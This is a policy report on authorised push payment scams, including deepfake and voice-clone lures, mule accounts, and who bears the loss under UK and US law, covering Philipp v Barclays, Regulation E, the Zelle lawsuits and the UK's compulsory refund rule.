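# Who pays when AI-enabled payment scams multiply: liability rules, bank incentives and financial stability

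## How payment scams work and where the money goes

In an authorised payment scam, a criminal deceives someone into approving a payment. The victim logs in to her own bank account, passes the security checks and sends the money herself, believing she is paying a seller, investing her savings or protecting her account. British sources call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the payer "pushes" the money out instead of letting a shop or a utility company pull it. "Banks" here includes e-money and payment firms, which also hold such accounts.

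Victims in the UK lost £316m this way in the first half of 2026, across 138,345 recorded cases, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Most cases are small. Purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, made up about 69% of the cases but only £66m of the losses, while investment fraud accounted for £126.3m.

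Criminals seldom give the money back, so somebody else has to bear the loss. That could be the customer, the sending bank (the victim's own), the receiving bank (which holds the account the victim pays into), or the online platform or telecoms firm that carried the criminal's message. Countries differ on which of them should pay and on what conditions. The choice matters more if artificial intelligence makes scams cheaper to run, because a rule that works at today's volume of fraud may not work at several times that volume.

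### Authorised and unauthorised payments

An unauthorised payment is one the account holder never agreed to, such as a purchase made with stolen card details or a transfer made by a thief who has got into a banking app. Customers have typically been liable for any transaction they authorised and have had varying degrees of protection for those they did not, according to *Who bears the cost?* (2025) by Cenfri, a research group that works on finance in developing economies.

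Banks refund payments made by a thief because the money in an account is a debt the bank owes the customer, and the bank may reduce that debt only when the customer tells it to. If a thief gives the instruction, the bank has paid out its own money and still owes the customer the full balance, which the refund restores. Refunds also have a practical justification, because the bank chooses the cards, passwords and checks that the thief got past, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to improve them.

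Neither argument easily applies to a payment that the customer made herself. The bank carried out a genuine instruction from the right person, and its security worked as intended. Anyone who wants the bank to refund her needs a further argument, such as that the bank could have spotted the fraud. The UK accepted an argument of that sort in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised scams.

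Whether a payment is legally authorised depends on who gave the instruction, and the customer may have been deceived in either case. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes criminals who talk customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to add the victim's card to a digital wallet or to buy things online. These losses count as unauthorised, and banks refund almost all card fraud. If the criminal instead persuades the customer to make a transfer herself, the loss counts as authorised. Her mistake is much the same, but for most of the history of electronic banking she was much less likely to get a refund for the transfer.

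### From first contact to the transfer

A leak from two groups of scam call centres makes it possible to follow one scam closely. The victim was a British tradesman whom reporters call Mark. His case began, according to OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, with a video of the broadcaster Ben Fogle apparently making money by trading. It seems to have been a deepfake, meaning synthetic footage of a real person. (OCCRP, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, is a network of investigative journalists.)

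At this stage, only the platform that carries the video can see any sign of the scam. If the video is a paid advert, the platform also knows who bought it, and can check the buyer or take the advert down. The victim's bank does not know that he has watched it. A telecoms firm is in a similar position when a scam starts with a call. It may be able to tell that the displayed number is false, but it does not hear the conversation. Firms can pool some of what they know. When UK Finance tested sharing intelligence with one major platform, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%.

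The fraudster then has to persuade the victim to pay. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, identifies four main weaknesses that fraudsters exploit: attraction to scarce opportunities, willingness to trust, a tendency to take a convincing appearance for the truth, and susceptibility to being rushed. The mix varies by scam. A caller who claims that thieves are emptying your account relies heavily on haste, whereas an investment scam can unfold slowly. According to Coast FM's *Radio DJ's parents conned out of £20,000* (2026), the parents of the radio presenter Andy Bush took daily calls for several weeks from a man named "John" after a bogus advert that used a photograph of the consumer-finance campaigner Martin Lewis. Mark spent hours on the phone with a woman who called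 herself Liliana Molina, and watched his supposed profits grow on a fake trading site. Hardly any firm can observe this persuasion, because it happens in private calls and messages.

The sending bank has a chance to stop the scam when the victim sets up the payment. It knows the customer's habits and can see whether the payee is new or the amount unusual. UK banks can also check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account, which is known as confirmation of payee. The bank can warn the customer, ask questions, delay the payment or refuse it.

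Scammers coach their victims to get past bank checks. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liliana, a scammer, urged Mark to open an account at Chase's digital bank in the UK and told him to say, if anyone asked, that his £7,000 was for theatre tickets. It also describes a British woman whose bank let through a first payment of £5,000 but blocked the ones after it. The scammers emailed her three invoices for construction materials to show the bank. When the invoices didn't work, they gave her different accounts to pay, and she sent another £22,000 over the following weeks.

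Scammers probably find it harder to script a victim's conversation with staff in a branch. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, British branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police while the customer is still at the counter. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8m in 2025. But victims made only about 1% of that year's scam payments in a branch, and 79% on a mobile banking app.

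### Why an instant payment is hard to recall

About 94% of UK scam payments in 2025 went through Faster Payments, the system that moves money between British bank accounts, usually within seconds and at any hour. The receiving bank credits the payee at once, and the payee can spend the money or send it on.

From then on the sending bank cannot reverse the transfer itself, because it has no power to debit an account at another bank. It has to ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left. The receiving bank needs grounds to take money from its own customer, who might be an honest seller in a dispute with a buyer. With card payments, by contrast, the card networks' chargeback procedure lets a buyer's bank reclaim money from the seller's bank when, for example, goods do not arrive. Criminals who run purchase scams have good reason to avoid chargebacks, and UK Finance notes that they persuade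 buyers to pay by bank transfer even where the marketplace offers a secure way to pay.

British firms try to catch the money through a shared platform, on which the victim's bank can open a case in real time and alert the bank that received the funds. This works only while the money is still in the account, so recovery depends heavily on how soon the victim realises. Someone who becomes suspicious as soon as the call ends has some chance of getting the money back, but victims of investment and romance scams can take years to find out.

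Payments could be slowed down, but this would make them less useful to legitimate users. A person selling a car can hand over the keys when the money arrives only because the buyer cannot take the money back an hour later. Axiom Economics makes the general point that delaying or stopping legitimate payments does economic and social harm, which should be weighed against the fraud prevented.

Published totals do not show how much stolen money banks recover. UK victims got back £354.3m in 2025, or 61% of their losses, but UK Finance counts refunds from banks' own funds together with money recovered from receiving accounts. Victims are reimbursed either way, but criminals keep the stolen money when banks fund the refund themselves.

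### Mule accounts and the way out

The account that receives the money is usually a mule account, which a criminal uses to take in stolen money and pass it on. It is held in someone else's name, such as that of a student who rented out his account for a fee or a company with a nominal owner. Police who trace the payment therefore find the mule first and may never reach the criminal. British banks closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to AMLP Forum's account of a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator.

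Call centres can order such accounts on demand. When Mark agreed to invest, Liliana messaged her finance department: "I need UK details for 7k please." The department contacted Bankio, a service that operates through the messaging app Telegram and corresponds to no registered company. Bankio took a minute to produce an invoice in the name of a Bulgarian company with an account at Revolut, a digital bank. The whole exchange took nine minutes. In its instructions, Bankio strictly warned against using the words "investment" and "crypto" in the payment reference. Stocks and colleagues found that services like this charged the call centres between 10% and 17%.

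So the route for moving the money away was in place before Mark sent anything. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its report *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* describes a growing number of schemes that, like this one, plan the laundering from the outset, with networks of mules and a trade in bank and exchange accounts.

The leak shows more clearly what happened next to the money of another victim, a Spanish doctor. In October 2023 he sent €12,535 to the Santander account of a Spanish company that was a few months old. The next day it passed the money to a company in the UK, which had received €138,000 of his savings by the middle of November. His money was mixed there with that of other victims. Companies in Cyprus, North Macedonia, Hungary and Bulgaria then drew the funds out by billing others in the network for vaguely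 described services. The reporters could not trace where the money ended up.

The receiving bank is best placed to notice a pattern like this, in which a new company takes in money from strangers and sends it away a day later, because the sending bank sees only its own customer's payment. But the receiving bank can also have limited information, because some banks let payment firms issue "virtual" account numbers, which look like ordinary accounts but feed into one master account. When Stocks and colleagues asked the digital bank Banking Circle about two companies that had received victims' money, it replied that they were clients of its clients. The bank's direct customer is then the payment firm, and that firm is the one that knows, or ought to know, who is behind the number.

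The money often ends up in cryptocurrency or a foreign account, and victims sometimes help move it there. Cavaglieri's *Scam Empire*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, describes how scammers encourage victims to move money first to an e-money firm and then to a crypto exchange. The victim's main bank then sees a transfer to an account in the customer's own name, which looks harmless. In a Which? survey, nearly one in five people who had sent money to scammers had used a crypto exchange. An exchange or foreign bank could still freeze the funds if it were alerted in time, but the request may have to go abroad, which can take longer than moving the money.

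### Two cases

Two invented cases will make the differences between the laws easier to see.

**Case A.** A woman answers a call from someone who claims to work for her bank. The caller's voice is a clone, a synthetic copy of a real person's voice. The caller says criminals have got into her account and she must move her money to a "safe account" at once. She uses her banking app to send £10,000, which goes to a mule account at another bank.

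**Case B.** A man sees an advert on a social platform in which a celebrity recommends an investment firm. The celebrity is a deepfake and the firm does not exist. The man sends the supposed firm £40,000 over three months.

The loss in Case A is close to the average for its type. UK victims of criminals who posed as police or bank staff lost about £9,200 per case in 2025, according to UK Finance. The loss in Case B is well above the average for investment scams, which was about £14,900.

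The woman's bank has very little time to judge a single payment. It can see that the payee is new, and a name check may show that the "safe account" belongs to a stranger, which the caller will have to explain away. The telecoms firm carried the call. The receiving bank sees £10,000 arrive and leave soon afterwards.

In Case B, the platform showed the advert and may have been paid for it. The man's bank has three months to question him, but he believes in the firm and will vouch for it. UK Finance says that people in his position tend to go ahead despite warnings, and that these scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual. By the time he tries to withdraw his profits, the first money he sent has been gone for three months.

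## The case for leaving the loss with the customer who approved the payment

The customers in Cases A and B told their banks to pay, and the banks paid. The simplest rule for such payments leaves the loss with the customer, who can sue the criminal if he is found. The United States still applies this rule to most payment scams, and UK banks had no general legal duty to refund victims until October 2024.

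### The argument for the rule

A bank account is useful because the customer can rely on the bank to pay when she asks. English law therefore gives the bank a strict duty to carry out a clear instruction promptly if the account has enough money, and no duty to ask whether the payment is wise. If the law also made the bank liable whenever it paid despite good grounds to suspect a scam, a bank with doubts would risk a claim from the customer if it paid, and also if it refused a payment that turned out to be legitimate.

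A bank that refuses a payment because it suspects wrongdoing risks liability to its customer. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt describes a 2011 New Zealand case in which a bank refused to make a payment because it believed that paying would help someone commit a breach of trust. No evidence of wrongdoing emerged, and the court held that the bank's belief, even if reasonable, was no defence to its customer's claim.

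Defenders of the rule also argue that the customer knows why she is paying, how she met the payee and how much she can afford to lose, while the bank sees only an amount, an account number and her past payments. The American Bankers Association, a trade body, made this argument in a court brief supporting Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit* (2026), the brief stressed that scammers' calls, texts and social media messages happen without the knowledge of Zelle and its banks. That is true, but banks know better than most customers which kinds of payment tend to turn out to be fraud. A woman who has never heard of the "safe account" trick may not recognise it, but her bank will have seen it many times.

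Refunding victims would also cost a bank's other customers money, probably through higher fees or lower interest. UK Finance's figures for 2025 imply total losses of about £580m, or a little over £10 for each of the country's roughly 55 million adults. Supporters of refunds can reasonably compare this small sum to an insurance premium, but people usually choose whether to buy insurance, and insurers can charge more to those who take bigger risks. If banks had to refund the man in Case B, customers who have never had £40,000 to invest would help replace his savings. According to the bankers' brief, liability could also push small banks and credit unions to charge for Zelle or leave it, and would create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

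The last argument concerns honest payments. The same brief puts the share of Zelle payments that nobody reports as a suspected fraud or scam at 99.98%, which leaves one reported payment in 5,000. Imagine a very good detection system that catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, about 200 would be scams and the system would catch 180 of them, but it would also flag almost 10,000 honest payments, or about 55 for every scam it caught. (These detection rates are invented, and the true share of scams is probably higher than the reported one, because some victims never report.)

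A bank can question a customer about a flagged payment before deciding whether to block it, and most honest customers would lose only a minute answering. When the answer leaves a liable bank unsure, it may have to refund the whole sum if it lets the payment through, whereas the customer bears most of the harm if it blocks an honest payment. The bank will therefore tend to block more payments than its customers would like. After a court ruling widened their potential liability for wire transfers, American banks said they might restrict customers' access to online wires, according to *Banks Say Court's 'Novel' Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business* (Bachman, 2025).

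But a bank that never reimburses scam victims saves little by stopping scams, so it will probably block too few. Making banks liable does burden honest customers, but whether that burden outweighs the benefit depends on how much fraud the banks prevent.

### Philipp v Barclays

The leading English case is very hard on the victim. In February 2018 a man phoned Dr Robin Philipp, claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority and to be investigating a fraud with the National Crime Agency. Over several calls he persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". Dr Philipp transferred £950,000 from an investment account to his wife's current account at Barclays. The couple then went to a branch twice in March, and Mrs Philipp instructed the bank to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates.

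On the first visit Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she confirmed it each time. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them of a likely fraud, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with her. When the police alerted the bank on 16 March, it froze the account. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send the remaining £250,000, and the couple told the bank's fraud department that they would lose a contract if the payment did not go out that day. They accepted that they were victims only after a third police visit. By then they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

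Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must not carry out a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding its customer. The High Court dismissed her claim, but the Court of Appeal held that such a duty could exist in principle. In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously found for the bank.

Much of the argument concerned the Quincecare duty, named after a 1988 case. A company, for example, may authorise a director to make payments from its account. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the director is stealing from the company, it must make inquiries before it pays. The Court of Appeal thought the same reasoning could protect a customer deceived by a stranger.

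Lord Leggatt disagreed. He thought the duty follows from ordinary agency law, whereas earlier judges had treated it as a compromise between efficient banking and fraud prevention. An agent has no authority to steal from the person he acts for, so a thieving director's instruction isn't really the company's, and a bank with good reason for suspicion has to find out whether the company has authorised the payment. When the customer gives the instruction herself, the bank has no such inquiry to make.

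The bank's duty to pay still has limits. A bank need not break the law, for instance by making a transfer it suspects would launder criminal money. It may have to make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe the customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money. Lord Leggatt also left open the possibility that a bank should pause when it knows something important that the customer does not, such as a reliable tip from the police. Mrs Philipp could not rely on this for the first two payments because she already knew the facts her lawyers cited: the size of the transfers, their destination and the unfamiliar payees.

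This last step is a questionable guide to policy. Mrs Philipp knew that the money was going to an unfamiliar company in the Emirates, but she did not know how often such payments are frauds, and Barclays was much better placed to know. This gap in knowledge may not matter to the contract, since a bank that must obey its customer has no duty to share its expertise, but it matters a good deal in deciding what banks' duties ought to be.

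Banks can also write contracts that give them more freedom to refuse payments. Barclays' terms allowed it to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, including one obtained by deception. Lord Leggatt held that this gave the bank a right to refuse but no duty to do so. Such terms largely remove the risk that a cautious bank will face claims whether it makes or refuses a payment. Here the right saved the couple £250,000, because Barclays refused to send the third payment.

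The judges left open whether victims ought to bear these losses, which Lord Leggatt called "a question of social policy for regulators, government and ultimately for Parliament". His reasons were partly practical, since a court has to decide what two parties owed each other when the events took place, whereas a regulator can consult widely, compare costs and limit claims in ways that are sensible compromises but do not follow from any principle. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed a law providing for compulsory refunds, but it would not have helped Mrs Philipp because it does not cover payments sent abroad.

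The court allowed her to pursue one part of her claim, that Barclays should have tried to recall the money sooner. She reported the fraud on 27 March, and the bank did not attempt a recall until 31 May, but Lord Leggatt thought the chance of recovering anything had been slim.

### How US law draws the line

In the United States the main statute is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which federal regulators apply through a set of rules known as Regulation E. Together they limit what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out the definition. A transfer is unauthorised if

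- someone other than the consumer initiates it,
- that person has no actual authority to do so, and
- the consumer receives no benefit from it.

A deceived customer who sends the money herself fails the first condition, however convincing the lie was, and the inquiry usually ends there. *Regulation E*, a blog post by Bankers Compliance, a firm that advises banks, says that if the customer pressed "send", "whether they were tricked or not, the transaction was authorized."

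As in the UK, the result changes if the criminal talks the customer into revealing a passcode and then makes the transfer himself. The CFPB treats that transfer as unauthorised, because a customer who is tricked into revealing her details has not authorised anyone to use them. The bank also cannot make her pay more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card.

How much a customer can lose depends mainly on how quickly she reports the problem. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card or code. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and there is no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft. But the higher limits apply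 only to later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

Suppose Cases A and B took place in the United States, with dollars in place of pounds. The woman in Case A made the transfer in her own app, so Regulation E gives her no refund and she loses $10,000. If the caller had instead talked her into revealing a passcode and sent the money himself, she would lose at most $50, even if she took a week to report it, because reporting it sooner could not have stopped a payment that had already gone. Her loss would therefore depend on who entered the payment, even though the same cloned voice had deceived her in the same moment of panic.

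The man in Case B would lose all $40,000, since he made every payment himself. The Act also gives him no claim against the social platform that showed him the advert, because its duties apply to firms that hold accounts or provide the means of using them.

Regulation E sets a minimum. The CFPB notes that a payment network's private rules can give customers more protection, so the woman in Case A might still get her money back if her network had chosen to cover impostor scams and she met its conditions. Congress would probably have to amend the definition, which is written into the Act, to give every deceived customer a right to a refund.

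Wire transfers, which people often use for large sums, have traditionally had separate rules under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that the states have adopted. When a customer disputes a wire as unauthorised, courts ask whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, as Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025) explains. New York's attorney general is suing Citibank to bring part of this business under the stricter federal Act. In January 2025 a district judge accepted her argument for some components of consumer wires, the ruling that alarmed the banks. The appeal judges seemed receptive to Citibank's side at a hearing in April 2026, according to Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*. Their decision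 was still pending in early May, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026). Even a win for New York would do little for the man in Case B, because the suit concerns wires that thieves sent from customers' accounts.

### The suits over Zelle

Because the definition excludes most deceived customers, public authorities have instead argued that a payment firm can break the law by building a service that criminals can easily exploit and telling the public it is safe.

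The CFPB sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, and three of the banks that own it, but dropped the case in March 2025 "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. Fortune (2025) reports that this followed President Trump's dismissal of the bureau's leader and a halt to nearly all the bureau's work. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the claims had merit.

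New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own suit under state law in August 2025, relying on many of the same facts. She alleges that the company left out critical safety features, allowing fraudsters to steal more than $1bn from consumers. Zelle called the suit a political stunt and said she wanted to give criminals a blueprint for "guaranteed payouts".

On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond allowed most of the New York attorney general's case over Zelle to proceed. She rejected the company's argument that it merely runs a network and is not liable for other people's frauds, because the complaint concerns its own design, monitoring and marketing of Zelle. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) cautions that a judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true. They remain unproved, and Zelle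 planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026).

If New York wins, the operator might have to adopt stronger safeguards, but transfers made by deceived customers would still count as authorised under US federal law. Victims who want their own bank to pay would still need another legal ground, and recent attempts have had mixed results. A state judge has let a suit go forward against PNC Bank by a 76-year-old customer who lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill, though PNC says it had no obligation to step in (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). But a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that Citibank had ignored red flags while a romance scammer took nearly $4m from a Texas man's family trusts (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT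 Romance Scam Suit*).

### Does consent obtained by deception count?

The main objection to leaving the loss with the customer is that their approval meant very little. The woman in Case A agreed to protect her money from thieves, not to give it to them, and it seems harsh to make her bear the loss because she tapped "confirm".

US law already disregards a customer's approval in some cases. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, treats an ATM withdrawal as unauthorised if a robber forces the customer to make it. Anyone who thinks force cancels the customer's approval needs to explain why a sufficiently convincing lie does not.

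Lord Leggatt answers that a person who acts on a lie still means to do what she does. Mrs Philipp intended to send £700,000 to those accounts, although she would not have wanted to if she had known the truth. Under English law, people who agree to something because of a lie have a remedy against the liar. Someone deceived into buying a forged painting can cancel the sale and demand his money back from the seller, but not from the bank that transferred it, because the bank told him nothing false.

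The criminal who deceived the customer owes the money but has disappeared, so the loss must fall on either the customer or a bank, though neither lied to anyone. Defenders of leaving it with the customer say that a loss should stay where it falls unless there is a good reason to move it, and that another person's lie is no reason to make the bank pay.

Yet under Regulation E, a bank must already refund a customer when a caller tricks her out of her passcode, even though the bank is as innocent as it is in Case A. Defenders can answer that in the passcode case a stranger got past the bank's security. But if the bank could have recognised the transfer to the "safe account" as a probable scam and stopped it, the fact that the customer made the payment herself is a much weaker reason to leave her with the loss.

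## The case for making banks refund victims

Supporters of refunds argue first that banks have more experience of scams than their customers do. A bank can compare a customer's transfer with those that earlier victims made, and hold the money while staff investigate.

### Why the bank should pay

The argument applies even more strongly to the receiving bank, because the customer cannot see the history of the account she is about to pay. In *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), a guide to the UK refund rule, the Payment Systems Regulator accepts that no bank can reliably detect every scam but argues that receiving banks need a financial reason to try harder, "because they provide the accounts that fraudsters control and use".

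Banks can also absorb losses that would ruin a household. A bank with millions of customers can predict roughly how much its customers will lose to scams next year and budget for it. Banks refunded £249.6m under the UK rule in the year to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), or about £4.50 per UK adult. A small payment firm cannot rely on averages, because a single large claim might cost it a year's profit.

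Making banks refund victims gives them a new reason to stop scams, which a public compensation fund would not. A bank that pays for each scam saves money whenever it prevents one, and it can work out for itself whether better software, more staff or slower payments would save the most. Spreading losses is, on its own, just as good an argument for a public fund, since taxpayers can spread a loss more widely than any bank.

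Supporters would make the bank refund the woman in Case A even if it had done nothing wrong, just as it refunds customers when thieves steal their card details. A victim who had to prove that the bank was careless would need to see its records and probably hire a lawyer, which is difficult for someone who has just lost her savings.

### From a complaint to compulsory refunds

The consumer organisation Which? made a formal "super-complaint" to the payments regulator in September 2016. It argued that banks had too little reason to protect people from transfer scams, because customers bore the losses. The regulator decided against making banks liable then, but talks between banks and consumer groups led to a voluntary code in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. TSB, a mid-sized high-street bank, did not sign. It had made a broader promise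 in April 2019 to refund any customer who was an innocent victim of fraud, even if the customer had approved the payment.

By 2022 the code covered around 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to authorised scams. Firms outside the code refunded 48%, but that figure includes TSB, which refunded about 80%. Without TSB, the figure was 17%.

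Under the voluntary code, two victims of the same caller could fare very differently because they used different banks. Signatories also applied the code unevenly, and Frontier Economics found that receiving banks generally paid nothing, whether they had signed or not. Firms with the most fraud also have the most to lose by joining a voluntary code.

Parliament responded with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to introduce compulsory refunds for scam payments made through Faster Payments. The Bank of England adopted much the same terms for CHAPS, the system people use for very large transfers such as house purchases. Both sets of rules took effect on 7 October 2024.

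### What the rule requires

The victim claims from her own bank, which alone decides whether she qualifies. Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, sets out the detailed procedure in its *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026). The sending bank must alert the receiving bank within two business hours, and the receiving bank then has three business days to supply any evidence it holds. The victim should have her money within five business days of reporting the scam. The sending bank can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but it must reach a decision within 35 business days. In the rule's first 18 months, banks closed 82% of claims within five business days.

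Business hours run from nine to five on working days, so if a victim reports a scam at six on a Friday evening, her bank has until eleven on Monday morning to tell the receiving bank. The money will usually have gone by then, so the chance of recovering it depends on banks alerting each other faster than the rules require.

After the sending bank refunds the victim, it can collect half of the refund from the receiving bank. If the victim paid into accounts at several banks, those banks split that half in proportion to what each received. The sending bank cannot recover any part of a voluntary refund, such as one for a loss above the legal maximum.

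An equal split means the banks don't have to argue over who was more to blame, but a bank that warned its customer three times pays as much as one that did nothing. It also weakens each bank's incentive to prevent scams. If a safeguard costs £60 and prevents £100 of refunds, it is worth buying for a bank that would have paid the whole £100. Under the split, it saves that bank only £50, which is less than it costs, while the other bank saves £50 without contributing anything.

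The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, within these limits:

- The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, as an insurer would.
- The banks need not refund more than £85,000 per claim.
- The victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment in the scam.

The regulator allowed the excess to reduce moral hazard. The excess is trivial for the man in Case B but may matter to victims of purchase scams. Based on UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026, the average purchase scam cost its victim about £690, and someone who pays £80 for concert tickets that do not exist may get nothing back.

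The rule covers only payments between UK accounts, which excludes transfers abroad. The recipient can live anywhere, so a Bulgarian company with a British account number can qualify as a recipient. The rule also excludes payments for an unlawful purpose and payments by other routes, including cryptocurrency.

Civil disputes are harder to separate from scams. If a builder takes a deposit and does poor work, the customer must pursue him under consumer law for breach of contract, but if he never meant to turn up, it is a scam and the banks must refund the deposit. The customer may not know what he intended, and her bank has to decide from what she can tell it and what the receiving bank knows about him.

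The last main exclusion is a transfer to an account that the customer controls. If a victim first moves his savings to his own new account at a second bank, as Liliana urged Mark to do, only the payment out of that account is covered. The second bank is then the sending bank, though he may have been its customer for only a few days, and his longtime bank owes nothing.

These exclusions affect many claims. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and banks found that some 301,500 qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

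### When carelessness costs the customer her refund

A customer can also lose her refund by falling short of what the regulator calls the consumer standard of caution. She must

- pay attention to warnings about the payment from her bank, the police or another national authority,
- report the scam promptly once she discovers or suspects it,
- answer her bank's reasonable questions about the claim, and
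- agree to let the bank tell the police, or report the scam herself.

Only the first of these requirements concerns the care she takes before she pays. The standard does not require her to research an investment firm or to ring her bank back on a number she trusts. If her bank gave no warning, she can believe a very implausible story and still qualify for a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator expects a warning to be specific and to assess clearly how likely the payment is to be a scam, so a general fraud message shown before every transfer would not count.

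A customer who ignores a proper warning does not automatically lose her claim. Her bank has to prove that she was grossly negligent, which the regulator interprets as "a significant degree of carelessness", more than ordinary negligence. Banks may not use their terms and conditions to make the customer prove that she was not grossly negligent. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims for gross negligence.

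Vulnerable customers are exempt from both the standard and the excess. A customer is vulnerable if her personal circumstances, even temporary ones, make her especially susceptible to harm. The bank has to judge whether the vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself from the particular scam, so not everyone who is old or ill is exempt.

The Philipps' case would have been difficult. The police had warned the couple in person, and Dr Philipp lied to the cashier about the payee, so a bank today could plausibly argue gross negligence. Their lawyers might reply that a fraudster who could turn two people against the police had left them vulnerable. Such a deception is meant to make the victim ignore warnings, and the gross negligence standard gives little guidance on how far its success excuses her for doing so.

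### Why the cap fell to £85,000

The regulator at first proposed no cap, as under the voluntary code. In December 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator (2023) settled on a cap of £415,000. Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR confirms maximum level of reimbursement for Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) notes that this was the most the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, could award at the time. On 4 September 2024, less than five weeks before the rules took effect, the regulator proposed £85,000, the amount the UK's deposit-protection scheme then guaranteed each saver if a bank failed. It allowed two weeks for responses and confirmed the lower figure on 25 September.

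Payment firms had warned that large claims could bankrupt small companies and frighten off investors. Some respondents pointed out that a single claim could far exceed the minimum capital the law requires of certain e-money firms. The regulator estimated in *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) that a cap of £85,000 would still cover 99.8% of scams in full and about 90% of the money lost.

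Of the 147 people and organisations that responded, 120 wanted to keep the £415,000 reimbursement limit. Most of those 120 were individual consumers, and the organisations that took a side split evenly, 20 to 20. Which?'s *PSR consultation on Faster Payments APP scams* called lowering the limit "a significant U-turn" and described the justification as weak. The Payment Systems Regulator acknowledged that it had received no new evidence to measure how likely firms were to fail, and described its decision as precautionary.

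The lower cap affects few victims, but those few lose a great deal. If the Philipps had sent their £700,000 to British accounts under today's rule, and met the standard of caution, they would have been entitled to £84,900. Banks had reported 411 scams above £85,000 to the regulator, and nearly all involved several payments. The regulator took this as a sign that limits on single transactions would do little to prevent large losses. But a series of payments also gives a bank several chances to notice the scam, so it is odd to relieve banks of liability for these losses in particular.

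A victim who loses more than the cap can still complain to the ombudsman that her bank was at fault. If the ombudsman orders her bank to pay more, her bank cannot recover half of the extra sum from the receiving bank, which held the mule account. Unless the victim also complains about the receiving bank, the cap limits that bank's share to £42,450, and she and her own bank bear the rest of the loss.

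### Cases A and B in pounds

The woman in Case A sent £10,000 to a mule account at another British bank. Her bank may deduct an excess of £100, so she receives £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950. If her bank waives the excess, it pays the extra £100 itself. If she is vulnerable, her bank cannot deduct the excess, and the two banks share the full £10,000, as the regulator explains in its *Policy clarifications*.

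| | Customer loses | Sending bank pays | Receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, with the excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
| Case A, sending bank waives the excess | £0 | £5,050 | £4,950 |
| Case A, vulnerable customer | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Case B, paid into a UK mule account | £100 | £19,950 | £19,950 |
| Case B, through his own crypto account | £40,000 | £0 | £0 |

Her bank could try to reject the claim because the name check showed that the "safe account" belonged to a stranger. It would have to show that it had clearly warned her that the payment was probably a scam, and that she was grossly careless to continue while someone who sounded like a bank employee was explaining the warning away. If the receiving bank later recovered the whole £10,000, each bank would get back what it had paid and she would get the remaining £100.

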